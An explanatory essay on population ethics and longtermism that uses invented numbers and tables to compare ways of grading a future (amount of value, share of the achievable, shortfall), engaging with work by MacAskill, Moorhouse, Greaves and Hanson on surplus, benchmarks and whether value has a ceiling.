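# Judging a Rich Future: What Descendants Do With Surplus Resources and What They Could Have Achieved

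## Surplus resources and the question they raise

The ethics of the long-term future is the part of moral philosophy that deals with how well the coming centuries and millennia could go and what people alive now can do about it. Much of the literature concerns disasters, especially human extinction. A smaller part concerns what our descendants would do with their wealth if they survive and grow very rich.

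Suppose our descendants have thousands of times our resources but use only a small fraction of their surplus to do good. Their world might still hold more happiness and beauty than ours, but they would have passed up nearly all the good they could have done. Someone could call that future a success because it contains more good than the present, or a failure because it could have contained far more. Both reasons are true, so the facts about that future don't settle which judgment is right.

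MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, starts from a version of this worry. He argues that a civilization that avoids catastrophe could still fall far short of what was possible, and he proposes work on improving the futures in which people survive as a complement to work on preventing extinction. Shulman (2012), in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, imagines two civilizations that begin to colonise an otherwise empty region of the universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians like to turn star systems into large numbers of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as they can, and produce little welfare or even negative welfare. The question is how much of the region ends up supporting worthwhile lives and how much the colonists burn to go slightly faster. Shulman remarks that an even split, with no waste, could be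 half as good as a future in which the Eudaimonians took everything. That would be a large loss compared with the best outcome, but half of the reachable universe full of happy people would still far exceed everything in human history.

### Resources, subsistence and surplus

Money is a bad unit for measuring the resources of descendants this remote, because using it would require guessing at prices and tastes a million years from now. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, imagines colonists near the edge of an expanding wave of settlement and describes their resources in physical terms, such as mass, energy and negentropy. Negentropy measures how far a system is from complete disorder, and engines and organisms use it up as they run.

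Subsistence is what an agent, whether a person, a family or a whole civilization, must spend to survive and hold its place against rivals. Surplus is whatever remains. Some writers use "slack" to mean much the same thing, but the essay *Studies On Slack*, which credits the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz with the term, uses it to mean the absence of competition. One of its examples is a researcher who faces a job review every year. She can't take on a long project that might lead to a real discovery, because a colleague with five fashionable papers would beat her at the next review. Tenure would let her take it on. Slack in this sense is a condition an agent lives under rather than a quantity of resources, as surplus is. The two usually occur together, since an agent under little pressure keeps more of what it has.

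Hanson, an economist, predicts in *This is the Dream Time* that most of our distant descendants will live near subsistence level. A blog post written in reply, *What is "subsistence"?* (2009), mostly accepts the prediction but notes that what counts as subsistence depends heavily on how long an agent is trying to survive. The usual picture of a peasant with a small plot and a donkey is therefore misleading. To last a few seconds, a person needs only roughly the current temperature, gravity and radiation. To last a few minutes, she also needs air. To see the Sun become a white dwarf, she would have to overcome ageing, secure a lasting source of energy and end war. Surviving a trillion years might require galaxy-length particle accelerators as basic equipment. For a rapidly growing bacterium, the long term may begin after two or three minutes.

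*What is "subsistence"?* suggests that rivals may also force future beings to spend enormous amounts of energy just to prove their fitness and discourage predators. It compares this effort to the human immune system, which uses a lot of energy, sometimes harms its owner, and can never stop because new infections keep arriving. On this view, our descendants could live at subsistence in a way that looks lavish to us, perhaps with private spaceships as basic to them as donkeys were to peasants.

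If rivalry counts as a need, any figure for surplus has to specify whose surplus it is. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, gives the example of an arms race, in which two sides build large arsenals because each fears the other, although both would prefer to have smaller ones and spend the savings elsewhere. Considered separately, each side needs its weapons, but together they need far fewer. A civilization whose members have almost nothing to spare may therefore have a great deal to spare if they can make an agreement and keep it.

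### Valued ends

Agents can spend surplus on anything. Valued ends are the uses that are good in themselves by the standard of whoever is judging. Carlsmith's list of typical candidates includes consciousness (in certain cases), pleasure, beauty, leisure, concern for the weak and the prevention of suffering. He doesn't try to define goodness, and asks his audience to accept only that it is a different concept from power, even if the two sometimes occur together. In one of his examples, parents hire a security guard to protect their children. The guard supplies labour, the parents' care directs that labour, and the children are what the parents value. The guard's wages are therefore a cost of safety, and count as subsistence spending if the danger is real. Money spent on making the children's lives happier goes to a valued end.

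Whether spending counts as wasteful depends on who is judging. Hanson imagines our distant descendants looking back with disapproval at the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates that came with wealth. By their standard, we could have raised far more children but instead wasted our resources on advertised goods, medicine that didn't make us healthier and education that didn't make us more productive. Many people alive today would call some of that spending the best use they ever made of their money.

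In *When does competition lead to recognisable values?*, Millidge (2025) argues that surplus does not go to valued ends by default. Agents with slack can depart from what competition would force them to do, but most departures lead to nothing good, so in practice the agents drift and end up with strange results that nobody much values. He credits competition with producing cooperation and kindness among humans. A commenter on the talk accepted the point about slack but rejected the implied preference for competition, arguing that no natural force reliably produces goodness. Millidge mostly agreed. The commenter's position seems safer, and it means that the size of a surplus, by itself, is very weak evidence of how its owners will use it.

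The valued share of surplus is the fraction of surplus that goes to valued ends. A poor society can have a high valued share. Gowdy (2021) points to field studies from the 1960s and 1970s of foraging peoples, among them the San of the Kalahari and the Hadza of Tanzania, which described abundant leisure, rich social lives and an egalitarian social structure. If those studies are right, people with very few goods devoted a good part of their surplus to things that most judges would value. The valued share measures only the resources that go to valued ends, not what those resources produce. Two societies could each devote half of their surplus to music, and one of them could get much better music.

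### Grading on a curve

A teacher who grades on a curve marks each pupil against the rest of the class. A pupil who gets 60 answers right out of 100 may receive the top mark if everyone else got 40 and a low mark if everyone else got 80, even though she has learned the same amount in both cases.

Grading a future on a curve means judging it against some other outcome. That benchmark may be the present, an earlier age, extinction, or the best future our descendants could have brought about. Rich descendants can do better than their poorer ancestors almost without trying, so comparison with the past is lenient. The best future they could have achieved is a stricter benchmark, because it rises with every increase in what they could have done.

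The comparison with school fails in two ways. First, classmates sit the same exam with roughly similar preparation, whereas ancestors and descendants start with very different means, so outdoing their ancestors is weak evidence of how well descendants have used their chances. Second, a teacher can look up other pupils' scores, but a judge applying the strict benchmark has to estimate what a civilization could have achieved, and two careful judges may reach very different estimates.

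### Ancestors and descendants: an example

Invented numbers make the conflict exact. The ancestors have 100 units of resources and need 90 for subsistence. They spend 5 of the surplus 10 on valued ends. Their descendants have a million units, need 900,000, and spend 1,000 of the surplus 100,000 on valued ends.

| | Ancestors | Descendants | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000-fold rise |
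| Subsistence | 90 | 900,000 | 10,000-fold rise |
| Surplus | 10 | 100,000 | 10,000-fold rise |
| Spending on valued ends | 5 | 1,000 | 200-fold rise |
| Valued share of surplus | 50% | 1% | 50-fold fall |

Valued spending rises 200-fold, from 5 units to 1,000, while the valued share of surplus falls from 50% to 1%. A judge who uses the ancestors as the benchmark would call this a triumph, but one who looks at opportunity would see that 99,000 surplus units went to things of no value. If the descendants had kept their ancestors' habits, they would have spent 50,000 units on valued ends, fifty times what they did spend. Nobody can excuse them by saying they were harder pressed, at least in proportion to their resources, because subsistence takes nine-tenths of resources in both eras.

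The totals don't account for population size. If the ancestral population is counted as one person, then in a first version, population grows 10,000-fold along with resources. Each descendant has 100 units, needs 90 and can spare 10, exactly like an ancestor, but valued spending per person has fallen from 5 units to 0.1.

This version has a long history. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) gives a simplified form of the Malthusian trap, in which the resources that sustain a population grow only linearly, by a fixed amount in each period, while population grows exponentially, by a fixed multiple. Population must therefore outrun resources eventually. Hanson's *This is the Dream Time* allows for much faster economic growth but reaches the same conclusion. Income per head has risen lately only because income has grown faster than population. If income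 doubled just once a century, it would grow by a factor of $10^{3000}$ in a million years, but Hanson estimates that our galaxy has only about $10^{70}$ atoms, so income growth must slow down. He thinks groups that choose to have many children will eventually outgrow the economy unless strong central controls prevent it. A commenter on the essay considered such controls much more likely than Hanson does, because whoever is in charge has good reason to restrict reproduction once it causes trouble. The 10,000-fold rise in population is therefore one possibility among several.

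Very different societies could also have an average of 0.1 per head. For example, 200 people might spend all 1,000 units, at 5 each like the ancestors, while the other 9,800 spend nothing. Foresight Institute's *Iterate the Game*, a book chapter that discusses Hanson's prediction, forecasts a similar pattern, with most activity at subsistence and pockets of surplus that could still be orders of magnitude larger than our whole present world.

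The surplus column can also miss value. Hanson expects his near-subsistence descendants to be "basically happy". If they are, and if happy lives are good in themselves, then the 900,000 units that keep 10,000 people alive are producing something valuable even though they count as subsistence. Foresight Institute goes further and counts a greater total of thinking as a kind of wealth, alongside surplus. It argues that subsistence need not involve suffering. If the work that sustains the future requires no minds, nobody is there to suffer, and if it does require minds, miserable ones have no advantage at it over happy ones. In the first case, though, nobody would be there to be happy either. The second case is more hopeful, but it doesn't show that the minds would be happy, since a mind may be neither miserable nor happy.

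In the second version, population stays constant, and each person has a million units and needs 900,000 of them. No one physically needs 10,000 times as much food and shelter as an ancestor did, so here the 900,000 units go to arsenals and whatever else keeps rivals at bay. Valued spending per person rises from 5 to 1,000, the same 200-fold increase as the total. Someone who cares mainly about how much each person gets would call the first version a steep decline and the second a large improvement, though every entry in the table is the same for both.

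The constant-population version also shows how much the valued share of surplus depends on where subsistence ends and surplus begins. Suppose the descendants decide to prepare for a much longer future, or a new rival appears, and their needs rise from 900,000 units to 990,000. Their surplus then shrinks from 100,000 units to 10,000. If they still spend 1,000 units on valued ends, the valued share of surplus rises from 1% to 10%, even though there are no more happy lives or pieces of music than before.

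## Three ways to grade a future: amount, share and shortfall

The valued share of surplus describes how a society uses its resources. To judge the result, we also need the total value a future contains, $V$, and the value of the best feasible future, $V^*$. A judge can then report the amount of value, $V$, the share of the best feasible value, $V/V^*$, or the shortfall from it, $V^* - V$.

| Measure | Formula | Ancestors | Descendants |
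|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $V$ | 5 | 1,000 |
| Share of the achievable | $V/V^*$ | 50% | 1% |
| Shortfall | $V^* - V$ | 5 | 99,000 |

These figures rest on the assumption that each society could have spent its whole surplus on valued ends, so $V^*$ is 10 for the ancestors and 100,000 for the descendants. They also rest on the assumption that each unit of valued spending yields one unit of value, although value may rise more slowly than resources. The share of the achievable matches the valued share of surplus only because of this second assumption.

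The descendants do better than their ancestors by amount but worse by share, and their shortfall is nearly 20,000 times as large. Share and shortfall can also rank societies differently. A society that could produce a million units of value and produced 900,000 would have a share of 90%, far above the descendants' 1%, but its shortfall of 100,000 would be slightly larger than theirs.

### Where to put zero

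Calling one future better than another requires only a ranking. Measuring a shortfall requires a cardinal scale, on which the sizes of differences can be compared, and measuring a share also requires a non-arbitrary zero point. For example, a rise of 10 degrees Celsius is twice a rise of 5, whether measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. But a day at 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as a day at 10, because the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit.

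The ancestors' and descendants' shares depend heavily on where a judge puts zero. Suppose bare subsistence lives are good, and each unit of subsistence spending also yields one unit of value. A judge who puts zero at a society that merely subsists still gets shares of 50% and 1%. A judge who puts zero at extinction counts the subsistence lives too, so the ancestors achieve 95 of a possible 100 units, or 95%, and the descendants achieve 901,000 of a possible million, or 90.1%. Both judges find a shortfall of 5 units for the ancestors and 99,000 for the descendants.

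Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, measures from extinction. She identifies the value of humanity's future with what the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. If $E$ is the value of that outcome, the share becomes

$$\frac{V - E}{V^* - E}.$$

This fraction stays the same if we add the same number to every outcome's value or multiply every value by the same positive number. As Greaves points out, fractions of a difference require only an agreed reference outcome, not a privileged zero on the scale of value.

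Her definition also excludes value unrelated to humanity, such as the pleasures of aliens we never meet. Including it would make every share meaningless. If distant aliens enjoyed a billion units of value whatever our descendants did, then even the descendants who waste 99% of their surplus would live in a universe with 99.99% of its achievable value.

Aliens who would have taken our place are harder to leave out. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025), a supplement to MacAskill's series, defines value as the difference that Earth-originating intelligent life makes to the universe. Suppose our expected future is worth 10 and the best feasible one 100, and that aliens would have used all the same resources, equally well, had we died out. If we meet them and split the resources evenly, we displace half of what they would have done, which is worth 5. Subtracting 5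 from both figures lowers the share from 10% to about 5% (5 out of 95) but leaves the shortfall at 90.

Extinction is hard to use as the zero point on some moral views. Greaves notes that it is unclear how bad extinction is on person-affecting views, which hold roughly that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. Views that give strong priority to suffering may not count extinction as bad, and some people think humanity's early end would be good because humans harm other species. If a future is worse than extinction but the best feasible future is better than extinction, the first future's share is negative. If even the best feasible future is no better than extinction, the share is meaningless.

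### Measuring value with gambles

Nobody can count units of value in a civilization as they can count tonnes of steel, so *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) gets its numbers from comparisons between gambles. Suppose a coin toss brings eutopia on heads and near-term extinction on tails. The paper defines eutopia as more than twice as good as some other future if and only if the toss is better than having that future for sure.

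The same method can give any future a number. On this scale, extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. A future's value is the probability $p$ at which having that future for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability $p$ and extinction otherwise. This is also the future's share of the achievable value. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future mostly great if it scores at least 0.5 and a eutopia if it scores at least 0.9. They don't treat the 0.5 threshold as special, since going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55.

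A low share is much harder to accept when expressed as a gamble than as the result of a division. If subsistence lives count for nothing, the descendants' 1% means that their world is no better than a gamble with a 1% chance of the best feasible future and a 99% chance of extinction. If subsistence lives count as they did above, the gamble would need a 90.1% chance of the best future to match their world. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that such comparisons count against their view that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of what is possible. If they are right, a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction is a better prospect than the certainty of many a future that looks wonderful to us. But someone could hope for the gamble and still think it very wrong to take that risk on other people's behalf.

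The definition can't separate a person's caution about risk from her view of how good each future is. Two people might agree about how good every future is, while one of them thinks that gambling with extinction makes a prospect worse than its average outcome. She will demand a higher $p$ than the other person, so the definition will wrongly imply that she thinks ordinary futures come closer to the best.

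The method works for any moral view whose ranking of prospects meets four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- Continuity: if B falls between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of some further outcome into two prospects doesn't reverse their order.

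John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that numbers can represent any such ranking, and that the only arbitrary choices are the zero and the size of the unit. Setting extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 makes both choices.

Some moral views fail these conditions. A person might think that a future rich in knowledge is neither better nor worse than one rich in friendship, but that the two aren't equally good either. This view is incomplete, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that completeness is a very substantive assumption. They add that Erik Carlson has shown that some incomplete views still allow measurement by ratios. Someone else might hold that no gain could make up for a single life of torture, and so prefer a guaranteed but slightly duller world to any gamble with even a tiny risk of such a life. That view violates continuity. A more radical critic denies that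 outcomes are good or bad from an impartial standpoint. MacAskill suspects that even this critic will need some substitute for "the good" to explain why a trillion tortured people would be worse than a billion somewhat unhappy ones.

People who reject consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong, don't necessarily belong to these groups. They can rank every future and still refuse to lie or kill to bring about the best one. Those who reject the numbers may still say that the descendants could have done much better, but they can't say that the descendants achieved 1% of what was possible.

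### When dividing changes nothing

Suppose a judge accepts the numbers and compares several options that share one maximum. Dividing every amount by that maximum leaves their order the same, just as turning marks out of 50 into percentages doesn't change who came top. This is true of gambles too, because a constant passes straight through an average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{V^*}\right] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[V]}{V^*}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[V^* - V] = V^* - \mathbb{E}[V].$$

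Suppose the descendants' maximum is 100,000 units, and they can either produce 2,000 for certain or take a 10% chance of 30,000 with nothing otherwise. The expected amounts are 2,000 and 3,000, the expected shares 2% and 3%, and the expected shortfalls 98,000 and 97,000. The gamble is better on all three measures because the maximum is the same for both options. MacAskill and Trammell use similar reasoning to drop the chance of surviving beyond this century from their formula. They assume that no action under comparison affects that chance, so it scales every option equally and leaves the ranking unchanged.

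The curve therefore matters only when maxima differ. They may differ because two societies have different resources, as the ancestors and descendants do, because someone's choice changes what is possible, or because nobody knows how much is possible.

### Destroying opportunity to improve the grade

Suppose the descendants burn all but 100 units of their surplus and spend 50 of those on valued ends. Measured against what they can still do, their share rises from 1% to 50%, the same as their ancestors' share, and their shortfall drops from 99,000 to 50. Yet the value in their world has fallen by 95%, from 1,000 units to 50, and no one is better off. If $V$ represents how good a future is, then neither share nor shortfall, calculated this way, measures $V$, because both improve while $V$ falls.

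The amount can also rise while the share falls. If the descendants found a new energy source that raised their maximum from 100,000 units to a million, and they produced 2,000 units instead of 1,000, the value in their world would double but their share would fall from 1% to 0.2%.

An obvious fix is to keep using the maximum from before the choice. The descendants who burned their surplus then achieve 50 out of 100,000, a share of 0.05%, and the grade falls along with the value. MacAskill and Moorhouse also fix their benchmark. If "best feasible future" meant whatever now seemed best, an action that improved every possible outcome would also raise the standard, moving eutopia further away. They instead use the term for one particular future, as judged by someone far better informed than we are. MacAskill and Trammell likewise hold the best feasible future constant when they ask how an action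 would change the share. Otherwise an action might lower the expected value of the future and still raise the share, because the best feasible future had turned out to be much less valuable than people thought.

When one loss follows another, the share lost in each depends on the date of the benchmark. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. In its example, a totalitarian regime takes over the world, leaving only a slight chance of escape, and later that chance disappears. Under this definition, both events are existential catastrophes. With invented numbers, the takeover might cut expected value from 100 to 1, and the second event might cut it from 1 to 0. The takeover then destroys 99 times as much expected value as the second event, which destroys all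 that was left but only 1% of the original amount.

The best future still possible is useful as a ceiling, but it is a poor guide to a civilization's prospects. Greaves considers it as one reading of humanity's "potential" and notes that potential in this sense can shrink but presumably never grow. If you skip a party, you may permanently lose the future in which you met your soulmate there. But if a dictatorship has a 1% chance of falling, the best possible future may be as good as it was before the takeover, even though almost all the expected value has gone. Greaves therefore rejects this reading for defining catastrophes.

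### Not knowing how much is possible

Fixing the benchmark in advance helps less when nobody knows the maximum. Suppose the world is equally likely to be in a poor state, where the most anyone could achieve is 100 units of value, or a rich state, where the most is a million. A government has to choose between policies X and Y before it learns which state it is in.

| | Value in poor state | Value in rich state | Expected amount | Expected share | Expected shortfall |
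|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 90 | 1,000 | 545 | about 45% | 499,505 |
| Policy Y | 10 | 100,000 | 50,005 | 10% | 450,045 |

Policy Y produces about 92 times as much value on average, but X has more than four times the expected share. Choosing X gains 80 units in the poor state and loses 99,000 in the rich one. X still has the higher expected share because dividing by the maximum makes a unit in the poor state count as much as 10,000 units in the rich state. Expected shortfall ranks Y above X, as expected amount does, because neither policy affects which state holds or how much is possible in it. The average maximum is therefore 500,050 under both, so the policy that produces more value on average has the smaller average shortfall.

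A very cautious government might choose X for its worst case, since X guarantees at least 90 units and Y could leave only 10. That argument is about amounts, so it would be just as strong if the maxima were different. The ranking by expected share, however, depends on the maxima. If the maximum in the poor state rose from 100 to 10,000 and all four outcomes stayed the same, X's expected share would fall to 0.5% and Y's to about 5%. The government would then switch from X to Y, even though neither policy would ever reach the new maximum.

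Part of the trouble is that averaging ratios can give a different result from dividing averages. A post about charity evaluation, *1/E(X) is not E(1/X)*, describes an intervention with a fixed cost that yields either one or ten extra years of healthy life, with equal probability. If the intervention costs \$1,000, each year of life costs either \$1,000 or \$100, for an average of \$550. But the intervention yields 5.5 years on average, and dividing \$1,000 by that gives only about \$182 per year. The two calculations agree only when the benefit is certain. The government could avoid this problem by dividing the expected amount by the expected maximum. X then scores about 0.1% and Y 10%, in line with the expected amounts.

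MacAskill and Moorhouse make a related objection about uncertainty between moral theories. One way to combine theories is to set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 for each, then average the results. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than people had thought. If a theory puts no upper limit on value, that discovery made its best feasible future vastly better, so any good of a known size became a vastly smaller fraction of it. Someone using this method would have had to cut the theory's weight in an ordinary decision to less than a billionth of what it was. MacAskill and Moorhouse call that absurd, and it does seem perverse to give a theory almost no weight in ordinary decisions because the universe turned out to be larger.

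### Performance, waste and room for improvement

Even if the share doesn't measure how good a future is, it may measure performance, or how well a civilization used its chances. The ancestors' share of 50% reflects that they did a good deal with very little, which their amount of 5 doesn't show. But whether the share is a fair mark depends on the maximum used to calculate it. If an asteroid destroys all but 100 units of the descendants' surplus and they spend 50 well, 50% is a reasonable mark. If they destroyed the same amount themselves, the right mark is 0.05%, measured against the original surplus. The outcomes are identical, so a measure of performance has to include who caused the loss, which $V$ and $V^*$ don't record.

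The share also doesn't measure difficulty. Reaching 90% of a maximum of 100 might take only ordinary decency, while reaching 10% of a maximum of a million might take centuries of science and diplomacy. So although a low share shows that a civilization fell far below its maximum, blaming anyone for the shortfall requires further argument.

Waste is another possible reading. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that scientific and economic progress gave our generation the chance to create a truly flourishing world and that "we've squandered that opportunity". They point to war, poverty and the suffering of farmed animals. Their charge can hold even if the past was no better. The share measures waste as a rate, since a society with a share of 1% lost 99% of what it could have had, and the shortfall measures it as a total. Which measure matters more depends on the question. The society that produced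 900,000 units out of a million wasted a far smaller fraction of its potential than the descendants did, but it lost slightly more good in total.

Some of what looks like waste will be bad luck. Moorhouse and MacAskill place the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so only about one future in ten thousand does as well or better. A civilization that made no serious mistakes could still fall well short of that level. When Moorhouse and MacAskill call the present a moral catastrophe, they mean mainly that value has been lost, and they say that responsibility for the loss need not be widespread.

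The share works best as a measure of room for improvement. MacAskill and Trammell approximate the expected value of the future as $S \times F$, where $S$ is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century and $F$ is the expected share of the achievable if we do. With illustrative figures of 80% for $S$ and 10% for $F$, the future is worth 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Removing all the other losses would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. In general the ratio of the two gains is

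$$\frac{S(1-F)}{F(1-S)},$$

which reaches 361 when $S$ is 95% and $F$ is 5%. Dividing by the maximum does no harm here, because both gains are fractions of the same best feasible future.

A 72-point gap is a reason to work on closing it only if someone can close part of it, and MacAskill regards doubts about whether anyone can as the strongest argument against his position. An average share can also mislead about the worlds an action would save. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that our world is equally likely to be well run, with $F$ at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with $F$ at 1% and a 38% risk. The average $F$ is 10%. But if we learn that only our efforts prevented a catastrophe, the probability that we live in the badly run world rises to 95%, and our estimate of $F$ drops to 1.9%, so preventing the catastrophe was worth about a fifth of what the average suggested.

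When maxima differ, the shortfall is a better guide than the share to how much is at stake. The ancestors could improve by 50% of their maximum and the descendants by 99% of theirs, so by share the descendants have only about twice as much room to improve. But closing one-hundredth of the shortfall would add 0.05 units of value among the ancestors and 990 among the descendants.

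## How value grows with resources

Spending 1% of a surplus well achieves 1% of the possible value only if each unit of spending does as much good as the one before, and later units often do less. People pay for the most useful things first, so a town's second hospital saves fewer lives than its first. Someone may also hold the moral view that more of the same good thing is worth less, so the millionth lovely garden adds less to the world than the first. In either case, early spending accounts for a large part of the total value.

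In the running example, the ancestors spent 5 units on valued ends when they could have spent 10, and the descendants spent 1,000 when they could have spent 100,000. Let $x$ be valued spending. Here is the share of the achievable for each society under four functions from spending to value:

| Value of spending $x$ | Ancestors | Descendants |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: $x$ | 50% | 1% |
| Square root: $\sqrt{x}$ | 71% | 10% |
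| Logarithm: $\log_{10} x$ | 70% | 60% |
| Bounded: $x/(x+10)$ | 67% | 99% |

With the square root, a hundred times the spending yields ten times the value, so descendants who spend a hundredth of what they could still get a tenth of the value. With the logarithm, each tenfold increase in spending adds one unit of value, so 1,000 is worth 3 and 100,000 is worth 5. The bounded function approaches a ceiling of 1, reaching half of it with 10 units of spending and 99% with 1,000, so the 99,000 units that the descendants wasted would have added less than one-hundredth of the ceiling. The descendants achieve more value than their ancestors in every row, but they achieve a larger share of their possible value only in the last.

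The grades in the logarithm row depend on the unit of measurement. If we count spending in tenths of a unit, the ancestors get 85% and the descendants 67%. Extinction also can't serve as the zero point, because the logarithm is zero at one unit of spending and falls without limit as spending approaches nothing.

The result in the bounded row depends on setting $k$ to 10 in the function $x/(x+k)$, where $k$ is the spending at which value reaches half its ceiling. If $k$ is a million, the ancestors get 50% and the descendants 1.1%, almost the same as in the linear row. The descendants come out ahead only if $k$ is below about 1,010, which is roughly what they spent. So a ceiling on value puts the descendants ahead only if it is low enough for a wasteful civilization to get near it.

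### Easygoing and fussy views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view easygoing if it rates many futures as close to the best one, and fussy if it rates few that way. To make this precise, they consider the futures we might get if humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcome, whatever that is. A view is fussy if very few of those futures, say under 1%, reach half the value of the best feasible one. A fussy view doesn't imply that the future will go badly, because people might try harder. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them.

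Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy. They argue for this by considering the possible shapes of a value function, and some steps in their argument are much stronger than others.

### Value without a ceiling

Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that we could ever affect 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view with no ceiling, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. They assume that nobody else would have put the other galaxies to very good use. Anyone who accepts a linear view has to accept this step, which is just arithmetic.

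On linear views, a future that fills the galaxies can still fall far short of the best possible one. These views are separable, which means that the value of what happens in one region doesn't depend on what happens elsewhere. The best possible universe therefore repeats the arrangement of matter that produces the most value per unit of resources, as many times as resources allow. If that arrangement is a hundred times as good as an ordinary happy life that uses the same resources, a universe packed with ordinary happy lives has 1% of the value of the best possible one.

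Moorhouse and MacAskill think the distribution of value across possible uses of resources is fat-tailed, with a few uses far better than nearly all others, just as a few people are far richer than nearly everyone else. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though they suspect him of hyperbole. They also cite a survey by Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy, in which over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence, because the survey measured remembered intensity, which has no agreed unit and isn't the same as value. A twofold gap between someone's top two experiences also does little to show that the best use of a galaxy is a hundred times better than a decent one. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a better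 point when they note that human brains are all very similar, so the range of human experience probably understates what is possible.

They add that the argument holds even under uncertainty, because anyone unsure whether the distribution is fat-tailed should have a fat-tailed expectation. That is true of the expectation, but it isn't enough for their argument. Suppose the best use is equally likely to be 2 times or 1,000 times as good as ordinary happy lives. Ordinary happy lives would then achieve 50% of the possible value in one case and 0.1% in the other, for an average of about 25%. Averaging the multiples first gives 501, which wrongly suggests a share of about 0.2%. This is the same mistake as averaging the cost of a year of life. Someone unsure about the tail should also be unsure whether linear views are fussy about quality, even though they are certainly fussy about scale.

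A believer in linear value can also end up with diminishing returns. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a classical utilitarian might care most about the chance of producing an infinite amount of value. She would try the most promising methods first, so each further galaxy would add less to her chance of success. They reply that achieving such a future would still require aiming at something very specific and unusual, and that seems right.

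They spend little time on the other unbounded views. If value rises faster than resources, it could be worth accepting a high risk of extinction to settle space very slightly faster, which few people will believe. They also set aside views on which value rises ever more slowly but without limit, like the square root and the logarithm, because these views aren't separable, like bounded views, and still favour tiny chances of enormous value over guarantees of a great deal, like linear views. They also consider these views fussier than bounded ones.

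A view can be fussier than a bounded view and still be quite easygoing. The square root isn't easygoing, since the Milky Way alone would score 0.0007% of the possible value, but the logarithm is. Suppose value is the base-10 logarithm of the number of stars used well. The roughly $10^{22}$ stars within reach are then worth 22, and a galaxy of $10^{11}$ stars is worth 11, so using one galaxy out of 20 billion well would achieve half of everything possible. Wasting 99.9% of every star would lose only 3 points out of 22. Someone who finds a logarithm plausible therefore has an easygoing view on both scale and quality. Moorhouse and MacAskill give reasons to doubt that view, but they don't prove that it is fussy.

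### Value with a ceiling

The usual reason for wanting a ceiling on value is that linear views seem fanatical. Imagine a choice between a guaranteed utopia around our own star and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. If the utopia uses one star in $10^{22}$, then on a linear view the gamble is worth around $10^{17}$ times as much, which many people find hard to believe.

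A ceiling on the value of the whole universe helps less than one might hope. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can see, and it may contain vast numbers of alien civilizations. If our whole future is a small addition to an enormous total, value is close to linear over the range we can affect, because any small stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight. Suppose aliens we will never meet already supply a million units, and we apply the function $x/(x+10)$ to the universe as a whole. The descendants' share, measured by what they add, then drops from 99% to 1.1%.

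The calculation is correct, but it has an odd consequence. In that universe, the aliens have already brought value so close to the ceiling that the descendants could add less than a millionth of the ceiling value. The view is therefore fussy about an amount of value that hardly matters. If the universe is infinite and holds infinitely many happy aliens, the descendants can't add anything, and their share is undefined.

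An easygoing view therefore has to apply the ceiling to the difference that humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such views violate stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the rest of the universe holds 0 units or 10. Option A adds 10 units either way, for a total of 10 or 20. Option B adds 21 units if the rest holds nothing and 1 unit if it holds 10, for a total of 21 or 11. B is the better bet for the universe, since an even chance of 11 or 21 beats an even chance of 10 or 20. But if we apply $x/(x+10)$ to our own contribution, A scores 0.5 and B averages only 0.38. Someone who picks A on this basis accepts a worse prospect for total value in order to be sure that she made a difference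 herself.

That is a serious cost. Suppose someone accepts it and sets the ceiling low enough that a utopia around one star gets halfway there. She still has to decide how to combine goods, such as flourishing lives, with bads, such as lives of suffering. If $g$ is the quantity of goods and $b$ the quantity of bads, she can aggregate them separately or jointly:

$$\text{separately: } f(g) - f(b) \qquad\qquad \text{jointly: } f(g - b)$$

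Under separate aggregation, a tiny amount of evil can greatly reduce a civilization's value. A civilization could fill all $10^{22}$ stars and use them all well, except for one star's worth of suffering. Its goods would already be at their ceiling, so more goods couldn't offset the suffering. Its bads would be halfway to a ceiling of their own, so it would get only half of the possible value. One part in $10^{22}$ of world wealth, which MacAskill and Moorhouse put at \$400 trillion, is four-millionths of a cent.

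The descendants' 99% is just as fragile, because it assumes that the 99,000 units they wasted did no harm. If 10 of those units caused suffering instead, their share under separate aggregation would fall to $0.99 - 0.50 = 0.49$, or 49%.

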